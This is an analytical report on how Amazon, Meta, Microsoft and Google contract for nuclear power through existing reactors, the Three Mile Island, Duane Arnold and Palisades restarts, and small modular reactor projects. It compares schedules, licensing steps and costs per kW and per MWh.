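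Estimating the premium over the market requires a value for capacity as well as energy. In November, Talen sold 750 MW of capacity from another of its PJM plants for about $100 million a year from 2029 to 2036, or $365 per MW per day. At that price, capacity adds about $16 to the value of each MWh from a reactor. With energy at an illustrative $50 per MWh, Susquehanna's power would be worth about $66 per MWh on the market, so Amazon would be paying a premium of around $18 to $23 per MWh, or $300 million to $360 million a year at full volume. The estimate is very sensitive to energy prices, and the premium would disappear if energy rose to about $70 per MWh.

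The premium at Point Beach looks larger. Saving other customers $300 million over five years implies that Oracle's share of the power costs roughly $30 to $65 per MWh more than those customers would otherwise pay. Schulz reports that Point Beach meets about a third of We Energies' capacity needs but accounts for about two-thirds of its 2027 fuel budget.

For this money, a hyperscaler gets power from a plant with decades of operating history. It doesn't depend on an untested design or a reactor construction schedule, although it must still build its data centers and connect them to the grid. Old reactors can break down, but a supplier with other plants can cover for them, as Talen plans to do. That helps explain why Amazon and Meta have contracted for about 6,900 MW of existing nuclear output, more than four times the 1,610 MW of uprates in the four main US contracts. The 6,900 MW includes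 Meta's purchases in Ohio, Amazon's share of Calvert Cliffs and another 1,200 MW that Amazon is buying from Vistra, as World Nuclear News reported.

Apart from small uprates, none of this existing output helps the grid meet new demand. Wisconsin's electricity use could grow by more than 40% by 2032, mainly because of data centers, according to a draft report from state regulators that Schulz cites. We Energies applied to build a new gas plant the same day it announced its agreement with Oracle.

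## Restarting closed reactors: Three Mile Island and Duane Arnold

Restarting a closed reactor adds its whole output to the grid, which a contract for a running plant does not. Three US restarts are under way. Microsoft will buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and Google will buy most of the output of Duane Arnold in Iowa. Palisades in Michigan has no contract with a hyperscaler, but it is the closest to running. Together the three plants would supply about 2,250 MW, two and a half times as much as the uprates Google is buying from Constellation.

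No known commercial reactor has generated electricity again after its owner began decommissioning it, according to the Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026). The owners of the three U.S. reactors being revived closed them before their licenses ran out, largely because their electricity was considered too expensive. The Department of Energy is lending up to $4.4 billion to restart them.

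### What a restart involves

Todd Allen, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan, compared restarting a reactor to getting a car back on the road after it sat idle for a few years. The driver needs a valid license, and all the parts have to work.

An owner that permanently closes a reactor certifies to the NRC that the reactor has stopped operating and that the fuel has been removed. The plant keeps its license, but the owner may no longer load fuel or run the reactor. To restart it, the owner needs an exemption that cancels those certifications. It also needs license amendments that restore the emergency plan, the security plan and the technical specifications, which are the detailed conditions for running the plant. The NRC has to issue these together, according to Corridor Business Journal's *Duane Arnold licensing bundle could be issued by January 2028*.

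The NRC estimated that reviewing the restart requests for Duane Arnold would take 1,645 hours, about a third of what it budgets for a large ("extended") uprate. That estimate presumably excludes plant inspections. The review is probably shorter because the owner mostly wants to return to conditions the NRC has approved before, while an uprate changes the accident analyses.

Some opponents argue that the NRC has no authority to approve these restarts. Wally Taylor of the Sierra Club's Iowa chapter told the agency that neither the Atomic Energy Act nor NRC regulations explicitly provide for restarting a decommissioned reactor, and that the NRC was assembling "a workaround" from existing rules. The NRC does rely on existing rules and has already used them to approve the return of Palisades.

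The owner also has to find out what has deteriorated. At Duane Arnold, NRC inspectors have reported on the reactor vessel and radiation protection, and their inspections also cover pumps, valves, piping and the plant's structure. Some of this equipment is easy to replace, but problems in the reactor vessel or steam generators can be expensive enough to end the project.

Staffing is another reason to restart a plant soon after it closes. Operators must qualify on the particular plant, so former employees are valuable. Koons (2026) reported in *US Department of Energy awards up to $1.9B loan* that about 40% of the people who have joined Duane Arnold for the restart worked there before it closed. The engineering director, Paul Hansen, started at the plant in 1985 and came back from retirement. After another ten years, far fewer of these people would be available.

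The owner must order fuel long before the reactor can use it. Palisades needed 204 fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods that make up the core.

Finally, a closed plant may have lost its right to connect to the grid. NextEra Energy, which owns Duane Arnold, had planned to use the plant's connection for solar farms and finished two of them in 2024, according to Industrial Info Resources. MISO, the local grid operator, has a faster process for replacing one generator with another, but Duane Arnold did not qualify. FERC waived the rules in 2025 so that the plant could use this process and potentially avoid the normal queue for grid connections.

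### Microsoft and Three Mile Island

Three Mile Island had two reactors. Unit 2 partly melted down in 1979 and never ran again. Unit 1 ran until 2019, when its owner closed it for financial reasons. Constellation has renamed Unit 1 the Crane Clean Energy Center.

Constellation announced the Three Mile Island restart in September 2024, along with a 20-year contract for Microsoft to buy all the electricity, capacity and clean energy attributes from the 835 MW reactor. Utility Dive reports that Microsoft wants them for data centers across PJM's Mid-Atlantic and Midwest regions. The plant will deliver its full output to the public grid, so the contract avoids the co-location dispute that delayed Amazon at Susquehanna.

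The original cost estimate was $1.6 billion. Constellation gave the same figure in its *Request for Prospective, Limited Waiver* (2026), filed with FERC in March, but it took the number from an annual report published in February 2025, so the figure may not reflect everything the company has learned since. The Department of Energy closed a $1 billion loan for the project in November 2025.

Constellation first aimed to restart the reactor in 2028. In May 2025 PJM chose Crane as one of 51 projects for a faster connection study, and Constellation moved the target up to 2027. By March 2026 it expected the NRC's approvals in early 2027 and the plant to be physically able to generate electricity in the second half of that year. In July, NRC officials said the plant was on track to produce electricity by the middle of 2027, according to The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island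 nuclear plant progresses toward 2027* (2026). In August, Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, repeated the company's estimate of the second half of 2027.

The August date was therefore not a new delay and is still earlier than the 2028 target. By then the NRC had approved an amendment about the plant's fuel. In September the agency finished its environmental review and found no significant impact, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026).

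### Getting Crane's power onto the grid

In October 2025 PJM told Constellation that Crane might not be able to deliver its full output until the end of 2030. PJM had studied how running the reactor would affect the surrounding network and found potential overloads on ten parts of it, seven at 500 kilovolts (kV) and three at 230 kV. Preventing them depended on lines PJM had already planned, including hundreds of miles of new high-voltage lines as far away as West Virginia. Some were not due until December 2030, and many had already been delayed by years.

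Crane could still have started in 2027, but PJM would have decided each year how much power the plant could deliver. Constellation told FERC that this would be particularly awkward for a reactor. Running below full power for long periods can cause vibration and wear. The owner also has to order fuel and plan refueling well ahead, and pay hundreds of skilled staff however much power PJM lets the plant sell.

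Constellation's solution was to use another plant's grid connection rights. In PJM, a generator needs capacity interconnection rights to feed power into the grid as a capacity resource, and owners can transfer these rights between plants. Constellation had planned to close two roughly 50-year-old oil and gas units at Eddystone, near Philadelphia, on 31 May 2025. The day before, the US Energy Secretary ordered the company to keep them available because of an emergency shortage of power. But the order barred the units from counting as capacity, so their 760 MW of rights were unused.

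Eddystone is about 100 miles from Crane, but the two plants send power over many of the same lines, so giving Crane the rights removes some of the overloads that PJM would otherwise attribute to Crane. PJM's rules required a separate market power review and barred Constellation from changing the source of Crane's rights partway through the study, but FERC waived these rules on 1 June 2026, over the objections of PJM's Market Monitor.

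The waiver lets Constellation make the transfer but does not guarantee full deliveries. FERC said only that it could "potentially increase" what Crane delivers in the meantime and allow full operation before the end of 2030. Constellation's own modeling, however, indicates that the transfer, together with updates to PJM's model, would clear all seven of the 500 kV problems. Constellation is paying about $100 million to upgrade a line that accounts for one of the 230 kV problems, and it expects other projects to fix a second by June 2027. In March it was still looking for a solution to the third.

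Constellation's executives had said the Crane plant could restart in 2027 even if FERC refused the waiver, according to Nuclear News' *FERC approves Constellation waiver request on Crane restart* (2026). Without the waiver, though, Constellation risked spending three years or more selling less power than the reactor could produce.

If the Eddystone units eventually close, the net gain in capacity from the two plants will be only 75 MW. But Constellation announced the Eddystone closures in December 2023, nine months before the Microsoft contract, so without Crane the grid would probably have lost the 760 MW without replacing it.

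### Google and Duane Arnold

In 2018 the utility Alliant Energy, Duane Arnold's last major customer, paid $110 million to end its purchases several years early, and NextEra planned to close the plant in October 2020. In August 2020 a derecho, a long line of violent thunderstorms, hit the area with winds of up to 140 miles per hour. It badly damaged the cooling towers, and NextEra did not restart the reactor.

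On 27 October 2025 NextEra announced that Google would buy power from Duane Arnold for 25 years. NextEra owned 70% of the plant and agreed to buy out its two partners, S&P Global (2025) reported. One of them, the Central Iowa Power Cooperative, will buy 50 MW of the plant's 615 MW on the same terms as Google, which leaves about 565 MW for Google.

NextEra started on the restart well before it had Google as a customer, asking the NRC for the exemption in January 2025, nine months before announcing the contract. As with Clinton's license renewal, the application mainly kept an option open. NextEra probably would not have spent a billion dollars or more on a plant its previous customer had paid to leave unless somebody had agreed to buy the power. But in 2025 that buyer could have been another hyperscaler.

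NextEra expects to start generating in the first quarter of 2029. Its chief executive, John Ketchum, said in October 2025 that the plant might be ready in the last quarter of 2028, according to Utility Dive. Since then the project has cleared several steps:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Federal grid waiver | Granted in 2025 |
| State certificate | Granted in June 2026 |
| NRC environmental review | Draft in July 2026 found no significant impact; final version due by the end of 2026 |
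| Federal loan of up to $1.9 billion | Closed in September 2026 |
| NRC licensing decision | Due by 29 January 2028 |

The storm damage is fixable, since cooling towers are large but fairly simple structures. NextEra is building slightly larger replacements because it expects the restarted plant to produce more power. It is also replacing parts of a control room that Hansen described as mostly "'60s technology" and adding buildings for training, storage and maintenance.

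The storm also supports a broader objection to restarts. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, told the Associated Press that engineers designed most US plants for the natural disasters of the 1970s and 1980s, while climate change is making extreme weather more frequent and severe. Lyman thinks owners could restore these plants safely if they spent enough, but that they aren't doing so. NextEra has proposed changes to Duane Arnold in response to the derecho, and the NRC is evaluating the storm's effects. It will be clearer whether the changes are sufficient when the agency completes its safety review.

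### How the Palisades restart has gone

Palisades is the best evidence of how long a restart takes. Its 805 MW reactor ran from 1971 until May 2022, when Holtec International, a nuclear services company, took over the plant to dismantle it. Holtec began the work but did nothing irreversible. Michigan officials wanted to keep the jobs and the electricity, so they encouraged Holtec to reopen the plant and provided state money. The federal government approved a $1.5 billion loan in 2024.

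Holtec originally aimed to restart the reactor by the end of 2025. But in 2024 inspectors found signs of corrosion cracking in more than a thousand of the roughly 16,000 tubes in its steam generators. These tubes carry water from the reactor, so a leak can release radioactivity. Holtec repaired tubes by fitting metal sleeves inside them, which is much cheaper than replacing the steam generators.

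The NRC returned Palisades to operating status in August 2025, but Holtec did not finish the last major projects until mid-2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters final stage of work before restart* (2026). Holtec began loading fuel at the end of August 2026 but stopped in September because a fuel assembly had tilted after the loading machine released it. Holtec had a special machine designed and built in two weeks to retrieve the assembly, and the NRC approved its use. Work continued despite safety findings about the plant's work environment (Combs, 2026, *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings*).

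Officials were still too optimistic at this late stage. Energy Secretary Chris Wright visited in the last week of October and said the plant might restart by the end of November (Carmody and Smith, 2026, *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away*). On 30 November the reactor had all its fuel and its lid was back on, but it was in cold shutdown, with the cooling water below 93°C and no chain reaction (World Nuclear News, 2026, *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart*). Holtec still had to finish some work, test the safety systems, and heat and pressurize the cooling water before it could start the chain reaction, connect the generator to the grid and gradually raise the power. Wright also spoke of a restart before the end of the year, which is possible but leaves little time for problems.

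Palisades is therefore at least 11 months late. At the average US capacity factor, it would have produced about 5.9 million MWh in that time. The delay is modest for a nuclear project, and it came without a single disastrous failure, but it is long compared with the time the other two owners have allowed between the NRC's approval and first power:

| Plant | NRC approval | First power | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
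| Palisades | August 2025 | Not by 30 November 2026 | More than 15 months |
| Crane | Expected early 2027 | Planned for second half of 2027 | Roughly 3 to 12 months |
| Duane Arnold | Due by 29 January 2028 | Planned for first quarter of 2029 | About 11 to 14 months |

The other two restarts should go faster. Holtec had never operated a reactor, whereas Constellation runs the largest US fleet and NextEra runs several plants. Crane's previous owner replaced its steam generators about ten years before it closed, and Duane Arnold has none because it is a boiling water reactor. Both companies can also learn from Holtec's mistakes. The 2027 date for Crane seems achievable, but first power could plausibly slip into 2028.

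Palisades also shows that a reactor can restart without a hyperscaler. Rural electric cooperatives have agreed to buy its power, and governments have taken on much of the risk. Microsoft and Google are taking on some of the risk that Michigan took on at Palisades, though federal loans also support their projects.

### What restarts cost

Constellation is the only one of the three owners to have published a clear cost estimate. NextEra has not disclosed the total cost of Duane Arnold. Brian Bolster, a NextEra executive, told reporters that the company hopes to be "well inside" the $1.9 billion loan, but also spoke of "multiple billions of dollars". A total cost of $1.9 billion would be about $3,100 per kW. If NextEra borrows the full amount and the loan covers 80% of the cost, the usual maximum, the total would be about $2.4 billion, or $3,900 per kW.

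For Palisades, the same 80% limit implies a cost of at least $1.9 billion if Holtec borrows the full $1.5 billion. The actual cost is probably higher because the project has run late.

| | Crane | Duane Arnold | Palisades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 835 MW | 615 MW | 805 MW |
| Federal loan | $1 billion | Up to $1.9 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Total cost | $1.6 billion | $1.9–2.4 billion (inferred) | At least $1.9 billion (inferred) |
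| Cost per kW | About $1,900 | About $3,100–3,900 | At least $2,300 |

The $100 million line upgrade seems to be in addition to Crane's $1.6 billion. Including it raises the cost to about $2,000 per kW, still less than half the $4,800 average for Google's uprates with Constellation. Restarts are cheap per kW because the owner keeps the containment building, the reactor vessel and most of the pipes, which would cost billions to rebuild.

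Much of this advantage disappears in the cost of each MWh. An uprate adds output to a plant that already has its guards, operators and maintenance crews, so the extra electricity costs little more than its fuel. A restarted plant has to pay for all of them. The comparison below uses an 8% return over 20 years, a 93% capacity factor, and the hypothetical running cost of $40 per MWh from the Clinton example:

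| | Capital cost per MWh | Running cost per MWh | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crane | $24 | $40 | $64 |
| Duane Arnold | $39–48 | $40 | $79–88 |
| Google's uprates with Constellation | $60 | Mostly fuel, perhaps $5–10 | $65–70 |

On these rough figures, Crane costs about the same as the uprates and Duane Arnold costs more. Microsoft is reportedly paying roughly $100 per MWh for Crane's power, which would leave Constellation about $36 per MWh after costs, or $245 million a year. That margin would absorb a large overrun, since spending 50% more than planned would add only $12 per MWh. A delay could hurt more, because each year without deliveries would postpone about $680 million in revenue while Constellation still paid interest and most of the staff.

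These estimates assume that the plants can run for 20 years, longer than their current licenses allow. Crane's license runs until 2034, and Constellation has said it will seek to operate until 2054. If the NRC refused, Constellation would have about six and a half years to recover its money, and the capital cost would double to around $48 per MWh. Duane Arnold's license expires in February 2034, only five years after the planned restart. Over five years, the capital cost would be roughly $95 to $119 per MWh, so the project makes little sense without an extension. A 20-year extension would take the license to February 2054, almost exactly when Google's 25-year contract should end.

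### Why there are few reactors left to restart

US owners have closed 13 reactors since 2013. Three are the ones now returning. These are the other ten:

| Reactors | State | Closed | Approximate capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal River 3 | Florida | 2013 | 860 MW |
| Kewaunee | Wisconsin | 2013 | 570 MW |
| San Onofre 2 and 3 | California | 2013 | 2,150 MW |
| Vermont Yankee | Vermont | 2014 | 600 MW |
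| Fort Calhoun | Nebraska | 2016 | 480 MW |
| Oyster Creek | New Jersey | 2018 | 620 MW |
| Pilgrim | Massachusetts | 2019 | 680 MW |
| Indian Point 2 and 3 | New York | 2020–2021 | 2,000 MW |

They add up to about 8,000 MW, but none is a good candidate. Contractors have been dismantling all of them, and little remains of Vermont Yankee or Fort Calhoun. Some also had serious faults when they closed. Crystal River's concrete containment cracked during work to replace its steam generators, and San Onofre's new steam generators wore out far too quickly.

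Indian Point is the most tempting candidate because it could supply about 2,000 MW close to New York City. Holtec owns it too, and has already cut up important parts of the reactors. Other restarts are cheap because they reuse expensive equipment, some of which would have to be replaced at Indian Point. New York politicians also fought for years to close the plant. A restart might still happen if power prices rise enough, but it would cost closer to what a new plant does.

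Palisades, Duane Arnold and Three Mile Island are the only closed US plants that could still restart because they were among the last to close, and their owners had not yet destroyed anything essential when demand from data centers rose sharply. The national laboratory study that found a way to add 5.25 GW by 2030 includes 2.2 GW from restarts, about what these three would supply, so the total seems to include no fourth restart.

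More reactors could become candidates for restart if their owners close them, but that is unlikely while technology companies are competing for their output. The two unfinished reactors at V.C. Summer in South Carolina are sometimes mentioned alongside the restarts, but they have never run, so finishing them would be a construction project.

Ketchum, whose company stands to gain from restarts, said only a few plants could return economically. He expected the US to need 900 GW of new generation by 2040 and said restarts would meet less than 1% of that even if they all succeeded, according to Corridor Business Journal's *NextEra president addresses Duane Arnold nuclear plant's potential restart*. The three restarts now under way would meet about 0.25%.

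## Small modular reactors for Google, Amazon and Meta

Unlike uprates and restarts, new reactors don't depend on a limited stock of old ones, and Google, Amazon and Meta have all announced plans to support small modular reactors (SMRs). The plans total about 9,500 MW, more than ten times what Google is buying through Constellation's uprates. So far, only 50 MW seems to have a power purchase agreement, and none of the four reactor designs involved has ever run.

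### Why small reactors might become cheap

Large reactors are expensive mainly because they are hard to build. *Breaking ground on a new approach to construction* (Guerrero, 2026) cites a 2017 Department of Energy analysis which found that construction, not the technology, drives the cost of conventional water-cooled reactors. Thousands of people work on one site for years while interest accumulates, and a mistake by one crew can hold up the others. According to Latitude Media's *the non nuclear route to cheaper reactors*, the price is hard to predict because the US builds only a handful of reactors every few decades.

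SMR developers want to move much of the construction work into factories, where the same people can make the same parts repeatedly. The crew on site would mostly assemble finished modules. A small reactor also costs less in total than a large one, so an owner can start earning money from one before paying for the next.

The main disadvantage is the loss of economies of scale. A reactor with twice the output doesn't need twice as much concrete, twice as many welds or twice as many guards. A common rule of thumb in engineering is that the cost of a plant rises with its capacity to the power of 0.6. This gives:

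cost per kW of small plant / cost per kW of large plant = (small capacity / large capacity)^(−0.4)

A 300 MW reactor costs 68% more per kW than an 1,100 MW reactor of the same design. Developers hope to avoid some of this extra cost with simpler designs.

Building the same design repeatedly could make up the rest of the cost difference. Analysts usually assume that costs fall by a fixed percentage, called the learning rate, each time the number of units built doubles. At a learning rate of 20%, the fifth 300 MW reactor would cost as little per kW as the first 1,100 MW one. At 10%, reaching that cost would take about 30 reactors. This comparison favors SMRs, since large reactors also get cheaper with repetition.

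The first SMRs have neither advantage. Their developers must also finish the design, test new components, find suppliers and persuade the NRC that the reactor is safe. Later plants can reuse most of that work, but someone has to fund it first.

### Google and Kairos Power

Google and Kairos Power, a Californian developer, signed a master plant development agreement in October 2024. Kairos would build and operate a series of plants totaling 500 MW by 2035, with the first by 2030, and sell their output to Google under PPAs (Kairos Power, 2024). The agreement is a framework, and Google's obligation to buy presumably depends on the PPA for each plant.

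Kairos cools its reactor with molten fluoride salt instead of water. The uranium is in tiny TRISO particles, whose carbon and ceramic layers retain radioactive material even at very high temperatures. The particles are packed into graphite pebbles, and the salt flows past the pebbles and carries away their heat to make steam.

The salt's main advantage is that it stays liquid near atmospheric pressure, while water this hot would need extremely high pressure. The reactor can therefore have a thinner vessel, and Kairos relies largely on the fuel particles, rather than a massive containment building, to hold in radioactivity. But the salt freezes at about 460°C, so operators have to keep it hot, and it corrodes metal if impurities build up.

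Kairos is testing the design in stages. It first built a full-scale, electrically heated prototype with no nuclear fuel and pumped salt through it for more than 2,000 hours, according to World Nuclear News' *Kairos completes first phase of testing in ETU 3 reactor mockup* (2026). The next stage is Hermes 1 in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which will produce 35 MW of heat but no electricity. Hermes 2, next door, will be the first plant to supply power.

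This approach has already helped with one problem. While digging the foundations for Hermes 1, workers found unexpected remains of the uranium enrichment plant that once stood there. Kairos chief executive Mike Laufer said the company now knows how to remove similar remains at Hermes 2, according to Nuclear News' *Kairos Power breaks ground on first power-producing reactor in Oak Ridge* (2026).

Hermes 1 is running late. Its construction permit required Kairos to finish by the end of 2026. Guerrero reports that Kairos has asked the NRC to extend the deadline to April 2029 and expects to finish in 2028. Kairos broke ground on Hermes 2 in April 2026, and that reactor is due in 2030. Much of Hermes 2 will therefore be built by the time Hermes 1 starts up. If a serious fault appears in Hermes 1, Kairos may have to choose between expensive changes and a delay.

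Hermes 2 has also changed since the NRC approved it in late 2024. The permit covered two test reactors producing 35 MW of heat each and 20 MW of electricity in total, with a licensed lifetime of 11 years. Kairos now plans to produce 50 MW of electricity. That is 71% of the original 70 MW of heat, and no steam plant is that efficient, so the new version must produce considerably more heat. Kairos said in August 2025 that the change didn't require a new application or an amendment to the permit. But Kairos still needs an operating license, and the NRC will presumably examine the larger design closely.

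### Who buys the power from Hermes 2

The power purchase agreement for Hermes 2 is between Kairos Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility. TVA will buy up to 50 MW for the grid that supplies Google's data centers in Tennessee and Alabama, Kairos Power said. Google will buy the plant's clean energy attributes through TVA, according to Google's *Our first advanced nuclear reactor project with Kairos Power*.

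Google's payments are meant to protect TVA's other customers from the extra cost of a first plant. TVA's chief executive, Don Moul, said Google was helping to "shoulder the burden of the cost and risk". The companies haven't published how much Google pays or what happens if the plant costs more than expected.

Kairos Power hasn't published a cost estimate for Hermes 2 either, but the project needs a lot of money for its size. Kairos announced that the South Korean company Samsung C&T agreed in September 2026 to provide up to $100 million in cash and engineering services, subject to regulatory approval. That contribution alone could reach $2,000 per kW, about the expected cost per kW of the entire Three Mile Island restart.

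Google and Kairos described the economics differently at the groundbreaking. In a statement published by Kairos Power, Google's Corio called factory-based manufacturing "a proven path toward lower-cost, cleaner power". Laufer, of Kairos, said that nobody had yet proved that new nuclear technology could deliver affordable power, though he was confident that Kairos would. Laufer's description is more accurate, because Kairos has not yet completed a reactor.

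### Amazon and X-energy

Amazon has put more money into its reactor developer than into buying electricity. In October 2024 it led a group of investors that put $500 million into X-energy, a US company that designs reactors and makes their fuel, according to Nuclear News' *Amazon provides update on its Washington project with X-energy* (2025). The two companies aim to bring 5 GW of X-energy's reactors online in the US by 2039.

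X-energy's design, the Xe-100, produces 80 MW of electricity. Like the Kairos reactor, it uses TRISO particles in graphite pebbles, but its coolant is helium gas. Reaching 5 GW would take about 63 of these reactors.

The first four are planned for Cascade, a 320 MW project near Richland, Washington. Energy Northwest, a group of public utilities, would own the plant and could later expand it to 12 reactors and 960 MW. Amazon is paying for early development and has an option to buy electricity from the first 320 MW. When Amazon announced the project in 2024, it still had to finalize a power purchase agreement, according to Energy Intelligence's *Newbuild*. Two years later, the companies had disclosed no price, contract length or delivery date, according to Voltgrid News' *Energy Northwest Cascade SMR* (2026).

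In November 2026, X-energy hired the engineering company Fluor to work on the nuclear part of the Cascade plant. A joint venture of Kiewit, Black & Veatch and Aecon is responsible for the conventional part (World Nuclear News' *X-energy selects Fluor for second Xe-100 project* (2026)). But by the end of November the NRC had not received an application for a construction permit, and Energy Northwest had not decided to build.

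Cascade's review should be easier because the NRC has already permitted the same reactor design in Texas. In November it issued a construction permit for four Xe-100 reactors at a Dow chemical site there, the first US permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). Dow and X-energy had applied in March 2025, so the review took about 19 months.

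Even so, Cascade is unlikely to produce power before the end of 2032. If Energy Northwest applied for a permit in mid-2027 and received it 18 months later, a fairly quick four-year construction would finish around then. That would fit the original aim of supplying power from the early 2030s, which POWER Magazine reported in 2024, but with little time to spare. Constellation expects to have finished the last of Google's uprates by then.

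Fuel supply could delay the larger plan. The Xe-100 needs uranium enriched to as much as 15.5%, compared with less than 5% for today's large reactors. Few facilities in the world can supply this material, known as high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). X-energy's first plant for turning it into pebbles will be able to supply 11 reactors. The Texas plant and the first phase of Cascade would account for eight of those. The utility American Electric Power and X-energy are also considering a 960 MW project in Indiana, which alone would need 12 reactors.

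In its November quarterly report, X-energy described its arrangements with Energy Northwest and American Electric Power as preliminary and dependent on Amazon's development funding, according to Voltgrid News. A change in Amazon's priorities could therefore affect both projects.

X-energy's warning to its shareholders is some of the best evidence of additionality for any of these deals. Constellation and Vistra also credit their customers with making projects possible, but they benefit from saying so. X-energy was disclosing a risk to its own investors, so it had less reason to flatter Amazon.

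### Meta, TerraPower and Oklo

Of the three companies, Meta announced the largest SMR plans tied to specific projects. In January 2026, alongside its uprate contracts with Vistra, it signed agreements with TerraPower and Oklo that could supply almost 4 GW.

TerraPower, which Bill Gates founded, is developing Natrium, a reactor cooled by liquid sodium. It produces 345 MW of electricity, slightly more than the usual limit for an SMR. The plant can also store heat and use it to raise output to 500 MW for a short time (ANS, the American Nuclear Society). Meta agreed to fund early development of two of these reactors, which could deliver up to 690 MW as early as 2032. It also obtained rights to energy from up to six more, totaling 2.1 GW, by 2035.

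The 2032 date depends on TerraPower's first plant, in Kemmerer, Wyoming. The company broke ground there in 2024 and received a construction permit for the reactor earlier in 2026. It originally planned to finish in 2028, but in 2022 it announced a delay of at least two years because the only commercial supplier of its fuel was Russian. The Natrium, Kairos and Oklo designs also use HALEU, so the same shortage could affect all four developers.

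Oklo plans a 1.2 GW campus in Pike County, Ohio. Its reactors are also cooled by sodium but produce only up to 75 MW each, so the campus would need 16. The agreement lets Meta pay in advance for electricity, which would help fund the first phase. Oklo aims to start delivering power in 2030 and reach the full 1.2 GW by 2034.

A prepayment is a stronger commitment than an option, because the buyer pays before receiving any power. But neither company said in January how much Meta would pay or whether Meta would get its money back if the project failed. The 2030 date also looks very optimistic, because Oklo has never completed a reactor and the NRC rejected its first license application in 2022 for lacking important information.

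The agreements differ greatly in how much the buyer has promised:

| Buyer and developer | Firm purchase announced | Option, framework or goal | Money for development | First power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Kairos | Up to 50 MW: TVA buys the electricity and Google the clean energy attributes | Another 450 MW by 2035 | Google shares the cost and risk of the first plant; amount not published | 2030 |
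| Amazon, X-energy | None | Right to buy from the first 320 MW at Cascade; goal of 5 GW by 2039 | Led a $500 million investment; funds early work at Cascade | No date set |
| Meta, TerraPower | None | Up to 690 MW, plus rights to 2,100 MW by 2035 | Funds early work on two reactors; amount not published | As early as 2032 |
| Meta, Oklo | None, but Meta can prepay | Up to 1,200 MW by 2034 | Prepayment for the first phase; amount not published | As early as 2030 |

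The only announced PPA therefore covers about 0.5% of the total. The rest may still go ahead, but Amazon and Meta could let most of it lapse and lose only what they have spent on development. By contrast, Google's contract with Constellation already covers all 890 MW.

### What new reactors cost

No Western SMR has a final cost yet. The closest evidence comes from a canceled project in the US and one under construction in Canada.

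The canceled project was a plant of six reactors designed by NuScale, an American company. A Utah-based group of town-owned utilities planned to build it in Idaho. In January 2023 the estimated cost of the 462 MW plant rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, and the target price of its power rose from $58 to $89 per MWh, even after a federal subsidy of about $30 per MWh. The utilities had signed up for only about a quarter of the output, and the group and NuScale canceled the project that November.

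NuScale's target price of $89 per MWh would look reasonable to a hyperscaler today, since Microsoft is reportedly paying about $100 per MWh at Three Mile Island. NuScale's customers were small towns that could buy cheaper power elsewhere. A customer like Meta or Amazon might have saved the project, although the price could have risen again before the plant opened.

Ontario is building Canada's first SMRs at its Darlington site. In 2025 the government approved a budget of C$20.9 billion for four of GE Vernova Hitachi's BWRX-300 boiling water reactors, each about 300 MW. The first should enter service by the end of 2030. It will cost C$6.1 billion, plus C$1.6 billion for systems that all four will share. The other three average about C$4.4 billion, which implies a learning rate of almost 20%. The builders have yet to show they can achieve these planned savings.

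The most recent large US reactors are Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, each about 1,117 MW. They started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, seven years late. The owners first expected to spend about $14 billion, but the final cost was about $35 billion, including interest and money that the original contractor paid to leave the project.

| Project | Capacity | Cost | Cost per kW |
|---|---|---|---|
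| NuScale, Idaho (canceled) | 462 MW | $9.3 billion (2023 estimate) | About $20,100 |
| Darlington, Ontario | 1,200 MW | C$20.9 billion (2025 budget) | About C$17,400, or US$12,500 at 2025 exchange rates |
| Kemmerer, Wyoming | 345 MW | Up to $4 billion (2021 estimate) | Up to $11,600 |
| Vogtle 3 and 4, Georgia | 2,234 MW | About $35 billion (final cost, 2024) | About $15,700 |
| Google's uprates with Constellation | 890 MW | $4.3 billion (2026 estimate) | About $4,800 |

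The estimates differ in scope and age, which could explain small differences between them but not the much larger gap between new reactors and uprates. At an 8% return over 40 years and a 93% capacity factor, capital alone would cost about $129 per MWh at Darlington's budget and $162 at Vogtle's final cost. Google's uprates come to about $60, even with only 20 years for Constellation to recover the money.

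Vogtle also shows the risk of comparing estimates with final costs. If Darlington exceeded its budget by the same proportion as Vogtle, it would cost about US$31,000 per kW. That seems unlikely, because the BWRX-300 resembles existing reactors and uses ordinary fuel, and Ontario has recent experience of managing large nuclear projects. But all the SMR figures are still estimates. The uprate figure is also an estimate, though for a kind of work that reactor owners have done many times.

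### How many reactors it might take to bring costs down

The case for SMRs depends on later reactors being much cheaper than the first. The Darlington budget gives a rough idea of how many reactors it might take to bring the cost down far enough. Suppose a company sells power at $100 per MWh and, as in the Clinton example, spends $40 of that on running the plant. Over 40 years at 8%, the remaining $60 would cover a capital cost of about $5,800 per kW, or $8,300 if a federal tax credit covers 30% of the cost.

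The first Darlington reactor costs about US$15,600 per kW, including a quarter of the shared systems. These are the numbers of reactors a developer would have to build before the cost fell far enough:

| Learning rate | With the tax credit | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | About 7 | About 21 |
| 10% | About 60 | About 650 |

The learning rate matters far more here than the exact cost of the first reactor. A few customers could plausibly pay for enough reactors to make the design competitive at a 20% rate, but at 10% the tax credit would probably expire long before the developer had built enough.

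Past experience is mixed on whether reactors get cheaper as more are built. South Korea reported falling costs as the same companies repeatedly built similar reactors. In the US, reactors became more expensive in the 1970s and 1980s as utilities built more of them, partly because designs varied and safety rules changed during construction. Factory production should make repetition easier, but only if developers stop changing the design. Kairos plans to follow Hermes 2 with larger commercial plants, so some of what it learns will not carry over directly.

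The hyperscalers are also splitting their support among four designs. If all their plans succeeded, X-energy would build about 63 reactors for Amazon, while TerraPower would build eight for Meta. After three doublings, the eighth reactor would cost about half as much as the first at a 20% learning rate, or about a quarter less at 10%. Backing several designs protects the companies against a bad choice but slows learning on each one. Other customers can help, as Dow is doing for X-energy.

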